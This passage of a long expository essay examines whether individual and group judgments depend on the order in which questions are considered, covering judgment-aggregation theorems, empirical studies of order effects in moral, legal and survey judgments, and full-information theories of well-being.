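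The model also treats acceptance as all or nothing. The man might be nearly certain about freedom and only inclined to believe that service reduces crime, but the model would give both dispositions a value of 1. List thinks yes-or-no attitudes suit normative claims better than factual ones, and notes that an extended model could use degrees of belief. When people hold some values much more firmly than others, the simple model probably overstates how easily order could make them give up the firm ones.

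Gold and List use the same model to explain *framing effects*, in which people choose differently when the same options are described differently. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants considered a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options were described to another group in terms of deaths, 78% preferred the gamble. Gold and List suggest that a framing effect requires both dispositions that are "implicitly inconsistent" and descriptions that lead people to consider the relevant claims in different orders. People who read "saved" might first think that it is wrong to gamble with lives one could certainly save, while those who read "die" might first think that it is wrong to condemn 400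 people to certain death. The experiment alone doesn't show that people reason in such a sequence. Kahneman and Tversky instead proposed that people avoid risks when outcomes look like gains and seek them when outcomes look like losses.

### Why consistent members are not enough

A group can't protect itself by admitting only rational members. List considers groups that meet three conditions:

- Members may hold any views that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
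- Everyone's vote counts equally.
- The process reaches a decision on every proposition.

He also assumes that the group applies the same voting rule to every proposition and decides each one only by the votes on it. If the list includes p, q and "p and q", then under any voting rule the outcome can depend on the order.

Two of the three judges accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both". Any rule that counts votes equally and treats propositions alike must therefore accept all three propositions or none of them. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the rule accepts none but must still decide every proposition, it accepts "not p", "not q" and "both", which also contradict each other. Either way strong consistency fails, so order matters. For a larger court with an odd number of judges, List adds pairs of judges whose votes cancel out. With an even number, he arranges a tie between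 "both" and "not both", so the rule cannot accept exactly one of them.

Under the theorem, every rule that meets the conditions has at least one combination of views for which order matters, though order need not matter for all of them. A group can avoid this dependence on order by giving up one of the conditions. It can accept only what all its members accept, but then it has no view on anything that even one member disputes. It can also let one rational member decide everything, but then the other members have no say.

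The remaining escape depends on what the members think. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, all who accept it are on one side of all who reject it. The middle member then belongs to every majority, so the majority's judgments are hers, and they are consistent. This *unidimensional alignment* is related to Black's single-peaked preferences. The three judges can't line up this way because judge 1 alone accepts liability, judge 2 alone denies the breach, and judge 3 alone denies validity. Each of the three would therefore need one of the line's two ends.

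### How much damage order can do

The harm depends on how the questions are linked. In *Unanimity Overruled*, Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2013) examine contradictory sets of judgments that become consistent if any one judgment is removed. They assume that every voter is consistent and that no vote ends in a tie.

| Largest of these sets | What order can do under majority voting |
|---|---|
| Two judgments | Nothing |
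| Three judgments | Change the result, but never overrule a unanimous view |
| Four or more | Overrule a unanimous view |

Questions about the level of a single tax are in the top row because each conflict involves just two judgments, such as supporting a rate of at least 20% and opposing a rate of at least 10%. The court is in the middle row because its largest conflict involves the three judgments p, q and "not both".

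An example that List adapts from the philosopher Philip Pettit belongs in the bottom row. Three ministers agree that the government can increase spending on any two of education, health and defence without raising taxes, but not on all three. One wants more for education and health, another for education and defence, and the third for health and defence. All three oppose a tax rise. If taxes come up first, the government rules out an increase, then approves more spending on education and health, and has to turn down defence. If taxes come up last, it approves each spending increase by two votes to one and then has to raise taxes, even though all three ministers oppose doing so.

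With only three judgments, majority decisions cannot force a conclusion that every voter opposes, because any two majorities share at least one voter. If she is consistent, a voter who supported both decisions must also support any conclusion they force together. But three majorities may have no voter in common, and no minister supports all three spending increases. If the ministers stood for one person's three values, that person could commit herself in the same way to something that all three values oppose.

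Nehring, Pivato and Puppe prove that when a group ranks options, it can always settle the pairs in some order that respects every unanimous preference. For many other problems, no single order preserves unanimous agreement for all combinations of views.

Path dependence can also be mild. Suppose a committee is dividing 10 million dollars among three projects by voting on whether each should get at least one million, at least two million, and so on. If the median amounts members want for the projects are 5, 4 and 3 million, the majority votes add up to 12 million. Nehring and colleagues show in their 2014 paper that no order will then give any project more than its median amount. The order affects only how the two-million cut is divided, so no project ends up more than two million below its median. In rankings, however, a slight inconsistency among the majorities can make every answer depend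 on the order. Someone dividing her time among several values could treat it as a budget, and order would then affect her result less than it would if she were trying to rank whole ways of life.

### Choosing the order and misreporting views

When a group is strongly path-dependent, whoever sets the agenda has the same kind of power as in pairwise voting. A presiding judge can make the defendant pay by opening with validity and breach, or let her avoid paying by opening with liability. List compares this to rhetoric, in which a speaker changes someone's mind by rearranging what they already know instead of telling them anything new. A friend could sway the man thinking about national service in the same way.

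Fixing the order in advance would remove the agenda setter's power, but judges could still vote strategically. Suppose the court always settles validity, then breach, then liability. Judge 3 thinks the defendant is not liable because the contract was invalid, but she has just lost the vote on validity. As Peleg and Zamir point out, she can still get her verdict by voting that the defendant didn't break the contract, which she doesn't believe. The court then finds no breach, by two votes to one, and rules that the defendant is not liable.

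List proves that a member can gain by misreporting her views only when a different order would have changed the result. His proof assumes that extra votes for a proposition never count against it, and that a member likes one outcome at least as much as another if it is at least as close to her own judgments on every proposition. If order makes no difference, the group's answer to each question depends only on the votes on that question, so a member who misreports her view can only push the answer away from what she believes. When order does matter, one vote can affect later questions, and a member may gain by voting against her own view on a question she cares less about. So, as List writes, "path-dependence matters even when the decision-path is not up for grabs". But path dependence doesn't guarantee that any single member can gain by lying, since her vote may not be decisive.

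*Judgement aggregation by quota rules* (2007) studies rules under which a group accepts a proposition once enough members support it. It shows that when such a group decides propositions in sequence, being unaffected by order is essentially equivalent to being safe from strategic voting.

### When some questions should come first

Peleg and Zamir think the court has a rational way out of the paradox, because its questions have a natural order. The law makes liability depend on validity and breach, so the judges should settle those first. The defendant is liable whichever of the two they settle first.

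Their *sequential majority procedure* combines priority to the past with a majority vote on each question that earlier decisions leave open. They prove that, for a given order, it is the only rule that satisfies five conditions, some of them familiar from ordinary majority voting, such as counting everyone's vote equally. The condition they consider most important is *independence of past deliberations*, which requires each new decision to depend only on the decisions already made and the votes on the current question. How people voted on earlier questions doesn't matter, so a finding that passed five to four binds the court as firmly as one that passed nine to nothing. This makes the procedure simple to run, but it also explains how two narrow majorities can produce a verdict that most of the judges reject.

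The proof assumes the order is already set. It supports voting in sequence, but the choice of order needs a separate justification, such as the legal definition of liability.

Many sets of questions have only a partial order, as validity and breach do. *Aggregation theory and the relevance of some issues to others* (Dietrich 2015) represents such cases with a *priority graph*, in which arrows run from each issue to the issues that depend on it, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. The group first votes on the issues that depend on nothing else. It then follows the arrows, deducing an answer to each issue if the decisions on its premises imply one and voting if they don't. List's procedure is the special case in which the arrows put all the issues in a single line. The group can also use different voting methods for different issues, for example by leaving physics to physicists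 and planning in Brighton to its citizens.

This flexibility removes the guarantee of consistency that a single line of issues provides, because decisions on separate branches of a graph are made independently. If the court's graph had no arrows at all, the judges would vote separately on validity, breach and liability, and the original contradiction would return. Dietrich proves that the result is consistent if whatever is relevant to a premise is also relevant to the conclusions that depend on it, and if separate branches have no logical links that the graph leaves out.

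Sequential rules are most convincing where people agree on which judgments depend on which others, as they usually do about liability. The man thinking about national service has no such agreement to rely on. He could treat freedom as a premise and derive his view of national service from it, or he could treat his conviction that service is justifiable as a reason to doubt that freedom matters so much. A philosopher seeking reflective equilibrium is expected to reason in both directions, which a priority graph can't represent because its arrows can't form a loop.

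## Do people's moral judgments depend on order, and does reflection remove the effect?

List's theorem implies that order can matter for anyone whose dispositions conflict, but he left open how common such conflicts are. Psychologists and philosophers have tested for order effects by giving different people the same cases in different orders. Most of these experiments use pairs of moral dilemmas and vary only which comes first.

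### Push and Switch

Studies of order effects usually use the trolley problem. In one version, Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another, Push, the only way to save the five is to push a man with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. Most people think it is acceptable to flip the switch but wrong to push the man. One traditional justification for this distinction is the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that killing someone as a means to a good end is worse than killing someone as a side effect of pursuing it.

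Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs like this to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside academia. Among philosophers, 73% of those who saw Push first gave the two acts the same rating on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad, compared with 54% of those who saw Switch first. Order affected the other two groups about as much, and it affected ethics specialists no less than other philosophers.

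Later in the questionnaire, participants judged the doctrine of double effect itself. Of the philosophers who had seen Switch first, 62% endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also varied the order of a pair of cases about moral luck, in which two people behave identically but only one happens to cause harm. Among philosophers, 70% endorsed the doctrine when the order of both pairs encouraged people to judge similar cases differently, compared with 28% when both orders discouraged it.

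The shift in principle matters more here than the shift in verdicts. If order had changed only a philosopher's verdict on Switch, she might notice, in seeking reflective equilibrium, that it no longer fitted her principles, and correct it. But if she has already adjusted the principle to fit the verdict, she has no conflict to notice. A colleague who saw the cases in the other order could be equally satisfied with the opposite view. The order effect would also extend well beyond trolley cases, since people apply double effect to questions such as whether a doctor may give painkillers that shorten a patient's life.

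This is also the least secure of the findings. Schwitzgebel and Cushman repeated the test on 497 philosophers in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), and the shift in principle disappeared. Among philosophers who saw Switch first, 59% supported the doctrine, compared with 62% of those who saw it second, a small difference in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The confidence interval allowed for an effect of at most 6 points in the predicted direction, compared with 16 in the earlier study. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that changes to the questionnaire, which added cases about risky choices and dropped those about luck, may explain the different result. That is possible, but an effect that depends so heavily on the rest of the questionnaire would be weak evidence that order shapes people's principles in general.

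The later study did find that philosophers' principles depended on which cases they had seen. Instead of Push, some participants judged Drop, a case in which a lever opens a trapdoor and drops the victim onto the track. Afterwards, 32% of the philosophers who had seen Drop thought it morally better to harm someone face to face than less personally, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push. In Page's terms, their principles depended on what happened, not on the order in which it happened.

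### Firm verdicts and soft ones

The order effect on verdicts did replicate. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report how many people in the 2015 study gave both acts in a pair the same rating, counting philosophers and other academics together.

| Pair | Switch came first | Switch came second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |

Nearly all of the order effect comes from changes in how people rate Switch. On a scale where 4 is neutral and higher numbers are worse, Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Push moved only from 5.5 to 5.2. People who begin with Push condemn it and then judge Switch more harshly to match, while those who begin with Switch approve of it but still condemn Push.

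List's rule of priority to the past doesn't predict this asymmetry. Suppose someone is inclined to approve of Switch, to condemn Push and to think the two cases alike. Under the rule, if she considers their likeness before the second case, she will apply her first verdict to both. If she considers it last, she will judge the cases differently. Both predictions hold whichever case comes first. But people seem to hold some verdicts firmly enough to keep them regardless of what they considered before.

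Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, argue that this pattern is general. They propose that order changes only judgments of acts that people normally find acceptable, and only when the case just before involved an act they found unacceptable. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, gives their figures. When participants saw five cases ordered from most to least agreeable, 32% thought the agent should not throw the switch. In the reverse order, 68% did. For pushing the man, 76% and 80% thought the agent should not do it. Each group had only 25 people, so the size of the shift is uncertain, but the contrast between the two cases fits the larger studies.

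The same asymmetry appears in legal decisions. In *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, Troop and Lagnado (2025) asked 199 people to act as judges in two cases about a patient who wanted to die in hospital and donate his organs. One patient had multiple sclerosis and the other had depression. When the multiple sclerosis case came first, 62% granted the application, but only 39% granted it after ruling on the depression case. Most people refused the depression patient's application in either order.

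Their next cases involved shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate a crewmate. In one, the captain and mate secretly chose the apprentice. In the other, the crew drew lots and the captain lost. This time, seeing the more acceptable case, the lottery, first made people harsher. The conviction rate for killing the apprentice was 71% when that case came first and 82% when it followed the lottery case, a difference of borderline statistical significance. In a replication, the rate rose from 71% to 92%.

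A desire to be consistent can't easily explain why people moved away from their previous verdict. Troop and Lagnado suspected that the captain's case had made people realize that the sailors could have drawn lots. But when they left that case out and had a prosecutor point this out instead, 75% convicted, not significantly more than the original 71%. *Let’s not get ahead of ourselves* (2024) cites two other proposals that compete with the idea that people are reasoning about consistency. People may carry over their understanding of what causes what from one case to the next, or they may revise their beliefs in response to new evidence. The explanation matters because someone who has learned something from the first case has a good reason to judge the second one differently.

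### First prices and paired questions

Order can also affect values that don't involve dilemmas. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, asked business students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the upper half would pay 57% to 107% more than the others, depending on the product. Yet almost all would pay more for a cordless keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a better wine than for a worse one.

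In another experiment, students said how much they would want to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. An arbitrary first price influenced their answers, and they then asked for sensibly larger amounts for longer noises. When they heard several noises, each with a different suggested price, the first price had a lasting influence. This resembles priority to the past, except that the first commitment came from a number unrelated to the noise. The students' later answers were consistent with one another, so an observer who saw only those answers might have concluded that the students had known from the start how much they wanted to avoid the noise.

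The size of this effect is in doubt. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and colleagues, 2014) reported a repeat of the noise experiment in which the first price had a much weaker influence. People also have little experience of putting a price on tolerating noise, so the result may apply more to unfamiliar goods than to values they have held for years.

Opinion polls provide larger samples. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (2026), summarizing research on human judgment, mentions a well-known example in which pollsters asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. These are the results of that 1997 Gallup poll among people who answered both questions.

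| Answer | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| Only Clinton honest | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| Only Gore honest | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| Neither honest | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Same answer for both | 77.9% | 77.6% |

Starting with Gore, whom more people trusted, moved about 7% of respondents from "neither" to "both", but the proportion who gave both men the same answer hardly changed. Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context effects produced by question orders reveal quantum nature of human judgments*, predicted this regularity. For any two yes-or-no questions A and B, they expected

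p(A yes, then B yes) + p(A no, then B no) = p(B yes, then A yes) + p(B no, then A no).

They derived it from the mathematics of quantum theory, without assuming that the brain is a quantum device. In their model, a person's state of mind is a vector ψ, and answering a question projects it onto the part that corresponds to the answer. Let P be the projection for "yes" to A, and Q the projection for "yes" to B. The probability of answering yes to A and then yes to B is the squared length of QPψ. When A comes first, the probability of giving the same answer twice depends on ψ only through

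PQP + (1 − P)(1 − Q)(1 − P) = 1 − P − Q + PQ + QP.

Swapping P and Q leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the order of the questions cannot affect that probability. The order can still affect the probability of two yeses, because PQP and QPQ may differ.

The equality held closely across 70 national surveys, most with more than a thousand respondents. Wang and colleagues did not expect it to hold when a question also supplies new information. But the equality doesn't prove that the quantum model is right, since a much simpler model also implies it. Suppose a fixed proportion of people repeat their first answer, and everyone else's answers don't depend on order. Then the proportion giving the same answer to both questions is the same in both orders.

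The trolley cases don't follow this pattern. The proportion of people who rated both acts the same rose from 24% to 45% when Push came first. The comparison isn't exact, because the ratings had seven levels and the equality applies to yes-or-no answers. Still, the difference makes sense if people carry their verdict from Push to Switch but not from Switch to Push. In polls, people seem to copy their answers in both directions, while in moral dilemmas the order effect depends on which verdict is firmer.

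### How many judgments stay the same?

A statistically significant order effect may involve only a few people. Demaree-Cotton tried to work out how many. In one of the experiments she reviews, Nick lies about a defect in his car to sell it to Kathy, who is a stranger in one version and a friend in another. Of the participants who saw the stranger version first, 88% thought it was worse to lie to the friend, compared with 66% of those who saw the friend version first. Demaree-Cotton infers that a randomly chosen participant had a 22% chance of judging differently in the other order.

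She did this for every suitable study she could find, including a few that varied wording instead of order. Where the effect was statistically significant, an average of 80% of judgments would have stayed the same. She was responding to the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who had argued that such effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without independent support. He considered a 45% chance of error plainly too high, and the 20% of judgments that would have changed is far below that. Demaree-Cotton also expects order to matter less outside the laboratory, because people have stronger opinions about familiar wrongs than about runaway boxcars. This is plausible given how firmly participants condemned Push, but she acknowledges that it needs testing.

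Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, object that comparing different groups cannot show how many individuals would change their minds. In the car example, 28% might condemn the lie to the friend more strongly only if the stranger came first, and another 6% only if the friend came first. The totals would still be 88% and 66%, but 34% of people would be sensitive to order. The gap between two groups is therefore the smallest share of people who could have changed, and 80% is better read as an upper limit on stability in these studies than as an estimate of it. For this reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested the same people under different framings. A meta-analysis by McDonald and colleagues (2021) covers more research on moral judgment, but it concerns positive and negative wording, so it can't show how many judgments stay the same when the order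 changes.

The 80% figure, even if it is right, describes a single judgment. Demaree-Cotton considers the worry that several irrelevant influences might act on the same judgment, and notes that nobody had studied how they combine. Someone who works through many conflicts faces a similar problem. If each of five judgments had an independent 80% chance of staying the same when the order changed, all five would stay the same only about a third of the time. But the judgments might not be independent. Demaree-Cotton points out that the average would be the same whether everyone were swayed a fifth of the time or a fifth of people were swayed every time. In the second case, four in five people would be unaffected throughout the series.

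### Is it only learning, and does it last?

Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood argue that the research on philosophers measures the wrong thing. Most of these experiments record a verdict after each case, so people who see Push first have more information when they judge Switch than people who see Switch first. Horne and Livengood would call a difference a genuine order effect only if it appears after everyone has seen all the cases. They add that order can be relevant evidence, since a smile followed by a frown means something different from a frown followed by a smile. They also note that perception has order effects, which we don't treat as a reason to stop trusting our eyes.

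Schwitzgebel replies that professional philosophers are unlikely to learn anything from a brief description of a case they already know. As for perception, he thinks the size and frequency of the effects are what matter, and he and Cushman had found shifts of about 10 to 20 percentage points in every type of case they tried. He also points out that the shift in support for double effect meets Horne and Livengood's own standard, because participants gave their opinion of the principle at the end. That was a good answer to the 2012 criticism, but it relies on the result that failed to replicate. The shifts in verdicts are much better established, and the main argument against explaining them as learning is that participants already knew the cases.

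Regina Rini finds it odd that familiar cases produce an order effect. If someone asked Peter Singer about the drowning child, he would remember the answer he has given for decades rather than work out a new one. Rini suggests that the philosophers who shifted may have had no settled view, which would do little harm if they knew this and didn't base theories on their reactions. The 2015 study asked participants whether their opinions had been stable beforehand. Forty percent of philosophers claimed a stable opinion on trolleys and double effect, and they were no less affected by order than the others. Rini answers that philosophers may be reluctant to describe their professional opinions as unstable. She would prefer to test people who rely on these intuitions in their work.

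The critics and Schwitzgebel agree that a few minutes with a questionnaire probably don't change anyone's views for long. Horne and Livengood conclude that the effect hardly matters to philosophy. Schwitzgebel thinks the instability is the problem, because a verdict that changes from one occasion to the next is a poor foundation for a theory. Both could be right about different questions. A verdict that shifts temporarily is unreliable when someone consults it, but it doesn't make the outcome of a long inquiry depend on order. It could have that effect if a philosopher published the shifted verdict and then spent years defending it.

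Order might also affect the views of a whole discipline. In the trolley case called Loop, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the person on the side track. Michael Otsuka suggested in 2008 that other philosophers might accept turning the trolley in Loop because they first encountered it alongside Switch. Liao and colleagues later found that 56% of participants rejected turning the trolley in Loop after seeing Push, compared with 34% after seeing Switch, according to Demaree-Cotton. This makes Otsuka's suggestion more credible, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and found no strong relationship between the order in which authors presented the cases and their conclusions.

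### Telling people to reflect

If haste caused order effects, slowing people down should reduce them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this in 2015 on the 497 philosophers and on 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told a random half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides, different versions of each case and different ways of describing it, and made them wait at least 15 seconds after reading a case before answering. The instructions seem to have worked, since this half spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, twice as long as the other half.

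Reflection changed people's judgments. Only 39% of those told to reflect gave both cases the same rating, compared with 54% of the others. But reflection didn't detectably reduce the effect of order, among philosophers or anyone else, although the study had a 95% chance of detecting even a fairly small reduction. Expertise didn't reduce the effect either. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the cases the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. The gap was smaller among other philosophers, though that difference could be due to chance.

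Participants also chose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster, as in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. On the first problem they saw, 79% of philosophers preferred the risky response when the wording mentioned deaths, and 32% when it mentioned people saved. On the second, which used the opposite wording, preferences in the whole sample were closer to an even split. Seeing both wordings apparently pulled people towards a compromise, so their answer to a problem depended on whether they had already seen one with the opposite wording. Reflection made no detectable difference to this order effect either.

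This is good evidence that a minute's thought doesn't remove order effects, but weaker evidence about reflective equilibrium, which might take months. The participants thought about each case as it came, and nobody then showed them their two verdicts and asked whether they wanted to change either. Being asked to think harder about Switch might affect someone quite differently from being told that she had approved of Switch, condemned Push and rejected every principle that could distinguish them.

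### Showing people their own inconsistencies

The statistician Leonard Savage, who developed much of the modern theory of rational choice under risk, once found that his own preferences violated it. He changed them and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave 110 people, mostly students, a chance to do the same.

Participants first decided whether they wanted their choices to follow certain rules. One was *transitivity*, which requires someone who chooses A over B and B over C to choose A over C. Another was *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires someone who picks A from a set of three to pick A again when one of the others is removed. To make the decision matter, Nielsen and Rehbeck used a chosen rule to pick lotteries for the participant, for real money. About 85% of participants accepted each of six standard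 rules, while only about 10% accepted rules that prescribed the opposite.

Participants then chose among lotteries designed to tempt them to break the rules. For example, someone might pick a 20% chance of $10 from three lotteries that included a 40% chance of $6, but prefer the 40% chance of $6 when only those two remained. Wanting to follow a rule made people no more likely to follow it. Finally, the experimenters showed participants each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices. Participants could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave things as they were.

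| Response to a conflict | Share of conflicts |
|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 47% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% |

A few participants did both. People resolved most of their conflicts when they saw them, usually in favour of the general rule. But in more than a third of cases they knowingly kept the inconsistency, even though they could have removed it in a moment.

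Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one rule at a time. They tested whether people revised their choices to fit a standard rule more often than to fit its opposite, since some people might go along with any rule an experimenter gave them. People did favour the standard rules overall, but the result came from only two of the six, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. They then ran a new experiment on the latter with 451 Americans and confirmed the result, though the effects were smaller.

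They found no reliable difference for the other four rules. One of these is *independence*, the rule that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery should not reverse someone's preference between them. In an online experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck, people changed 31% of the conflicting choices to fit independence and 31% to fit its opposite. Bayle and colleagues suggest that violations of the more complicated rules are hard to recognize even when someone points them out. They also cite recent experiments by Humphrey and Kruse in which people continued to violate independence after reading Savage's arguments for it. Those people may have misunderstood the arguments, or understood them and disagreed.

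Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, then showed them where their answers conflicted with standard principles of rational choice. On average, the students' revised choices fit almost all of the principles better than their original ones did. Some of this change may reflect pressure to agree. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that experiments in this field all involve some form of "education" or "preaching".

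These experiments are closer to a reconciliation procedure than the trolley studies are, because people see a conflict and decide what to give up. But they measure whether people become more consistent, which doesn't show whether order affected their final views, since the man with the suit ended with consistent views in every order. Nielsen and Rehbeck randomized the order of the conflicts to guard against bias, not to compare what people decided under each order.

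Their procedure also stopped after one pass. They listed each participant's conflicts in advance and presented each one separately. Someone who changed a choice to satisfy one rule might have broken another she had accepted, and she would not have been shown the new conflict. Path dependence is most likely to arise when resolving one conflict affects the next. So these results are encouraging about people's willingness to correct themselves, but they provide little evidence about whether people would reach the same judgments if they resolved the conflicts in a different order.

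### Talking it over

Other people might notice what an individual overlooks. Troop and Lagnado tested this with 114 students, who judged the killing of the apprentice either alone or after discussing it in groups of up to six. The conviction rate was 72% in both conditions, but group members tended to adopt their group's verdict. Of the 64 students whose groups convicted, 57 also convicted privately afterwards, and of the 21 whose groups acquitted, 17 also acquitted. This dependence on the group is different from dependence on order, since every group considered the same single case, but it gives no reason to expect half an hour's discussion to lead everyone to the same answer.

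*Deliberative polls* are a more ambitious attempt. The organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, hold moderated discussions and sessions with experts, and then survey them again. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin, Green and colleagues, 2010) reports on one held around New Haven, Connecticut, with roughly 130 residents. They discussed whether to expand the local airport, which people already cared about, and whether neighbouring towns should share tax revenue, which few had considered. A randomly chosen half discussed the airport first, and the others started with revenue sharing.

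This is one of the few studies to randomize the order in which people seriously discussed real political issues. The researchers did so to separate the effect of discussion from that of the briefing materials and the rest of the event, since halfway through, each group had discussed a topic that the other had not. Discussion changed opinions on the airport only slightly and opinions on revenue sharing much more. This fits the moral experiments, in which weakly held views moved most. But the main comparison was between people who had discussed a topic and people who had not yet done so, so it doesn't show whether the two groups' final opinions differed. The topics were also a weak test of path dependence, because a person's view on the airport has little bearing on their view on revenue sharing.

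List, Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, used deliberative polls to study whether discussion makes majority cycles less likely. For each group, they measured the largest proportion of members whose rankings were single-peaked on the same left-to-right arrangement of the options. This proportion generally rose after deliberation, with larger increases on issues that people had thought little about beforehand and among those who seemed to have learned most from the event. Participants seem to have come closer to agreeing on what the disagreement was about, though they did not generally agree more about which option was best.

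If so, deliberation should weaken an agenda setter's power over the vote that follows, because a group with single-peaked preferences has a Condorcet winner. But order might still influence the discussion itself. Citizens who begin by discussing the cost of an airport could come to arrange the options from cheap to expensive, while those who begin with noise could arrange them from quiet to loud. An agenda setter could then manipulate neither group's vote, but the two groups could still choose different airports. The polls that List and colleagues analysed were not designed to test this.

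## Would a fully informed person's values depend on the route taken?

The people in these experiments thought for a few minutes or, in the deliberative polls, for a day or two. A philosopher who defines a person's good by her idealized values could fairly reply that none of them came close to the ideal, which is someone who knows everything relevant, reasons without mistakes and has unlimited time. If such a person would reach the same values whatever order she learned things in, order effects are just one way ordinary people fall short of the ideal. If her values would depend on the order, the definition is incomplete until the philosopher specifies one, and he needs a reason for his choice.

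### Full-information theories

In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) explains why philosophers turned to idealized values. On a subjective theory of well-being, something is good for a person because she has the right sort of desire for it. But her actual desires are a poor guide. She may be desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart without realizing that they are incompatible, or have no wish to eat pineapple because she has never tasted it and doesn't know she would love it. Most subjectivists have therefore looked to the desires she would have if she knew enough. John Stuart Mill helped inspire this approach. On his test, roughly, the better of two options for a person is the one she would prefer, moral considerations aside, if she were fully acquainted with both.

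In 1979 the American philosopher Richard Brandt turned the idea into a procedure, which he called *cognitive psychotherapy*. A person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive this process or result from it. A man who has avoided the sea since a childhood fright might find his aversion fading as he repeatedly recalls how safe his local beach is.

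Peter Railton's 1986 version is more like consulting an adviser. What is good for someone is what a fully informed version of him would want him to want in his actual position. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear liquids.

The philosopher David Enoch objects that subjectivists have no good reason to idealize. People replace a watch's batteries because the watch might show the wrong time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, they would have no reason to replace them. Similarly, Enoch argues, if desires make things good, there is no reason to improve the desires first. Sobel answers that information gives a person an accurate idea of what she is choosing between. He compares it to a careful test of which ice cream someone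 likes best. She might cleanse her palate between flavours and be equally hungry for each, and the testers might vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. They can do this without any view about which flavour ought to win.

Some order effects depend on a mistake and others don't. If the order of tasting gave someone a false idea of how pistachio tastes, the testers have a reason to discard her verdict. But she might taste every flavour accurately and still prefer pistachio in one order and lemon in the other. The testers then can't use accuracy to choose between her verdicts.

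### When the order of learning makes no difference

Lonnie needs to learn that he is dehydrated and that milk is bad for dehydration. As with Fred and the diamond, his goal stays the same, so he will end up wanting water whichever fact he learns first. In general, the order in which evidence arrives doesn't change the conclusion of ideal reasoning. Someone who updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, will give a hypothesis H the probability P(H | E and F) whether she learns E or F first.

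A fully informed person's values may depend on the order of the experiences that informed them, if those experiences change what the person cares about. Let *v* be a person's values, and let *f*(*v*) and *g*(*v*) be what they become after each of two experiences. The order makes no difference only if *f*(*g*(*v*)) = *g*(*f*(*v*)). Suppose a woman gives strangers' interests 40% as much weight as her family's. Reading a novel about refugees always raises this figure by 20 percentage points, and reading an essay about loyalty always halves it. If she reads the novel first, the figure rises to 60% and then falls to 30%, but if she reads the essay first, it falls to 20% and then returns to 40%.

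Brandt's procedure involves repetition, so suppose she keeps rereading the novel and the essay in turn. Her values settle into a cycle, close to 40% after the novel and 20% after the essay. Her starting point no longer matters, but which text she read last still does. These numbers are invented, and a real reader would be less affected by the tenth reading than by the first. But anyone who expects a single endpoint needs some reason to think that real people's responses, unlike hers, would lead to one.

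One possible reason is that an ideal reader would keep both texts in mind while deciding how much weight strangers deserve, instead of being swayed by each separately. The man with the suit could likewise compare his three claims all at once. This would remove the dependence on order if she can take in everything at once and doing so settles the question. Critics of full-information theories doubt that either condition holds.

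### The same facts in different forms

In 1988 the philosopher David Velleman argued that Brandt's test has no definite result, because people can represent the same facts in many ways, and how they represent them affects what they want. Someone wondering whether to give up meat could watch a film shot in a slaughterhouse or read a table of how many animals die there each year. Both might be accurate accounts of the same events, but the film is more likely to persuade her to stop eating meat. Telling her to represent the facts as vividly as possible doesn't help much, because a film of a family enjoying a meal with meat can also be vivid.

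Giving her every representation may not solve the problem, because unless she can absorb them all at once, the one she sees first may affect how she understands the next. If she starts with the film, she may read the table as a count of scenes like the one she watched, but if she starts with the table, she may see the film as one case among billions.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results on the disease problem offer defenders some support, since people who saw both wordings seemed to move towards a compromise. Perhaps after a thousand representations, the effect of any one would be negligible. That would answer Velleman, but only if later representations dilute the effect of early ones. If the table convinces someone that films are manipulative, and she stops watching films about farming as a result, her first impression will last.

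### Comparing lives by living them

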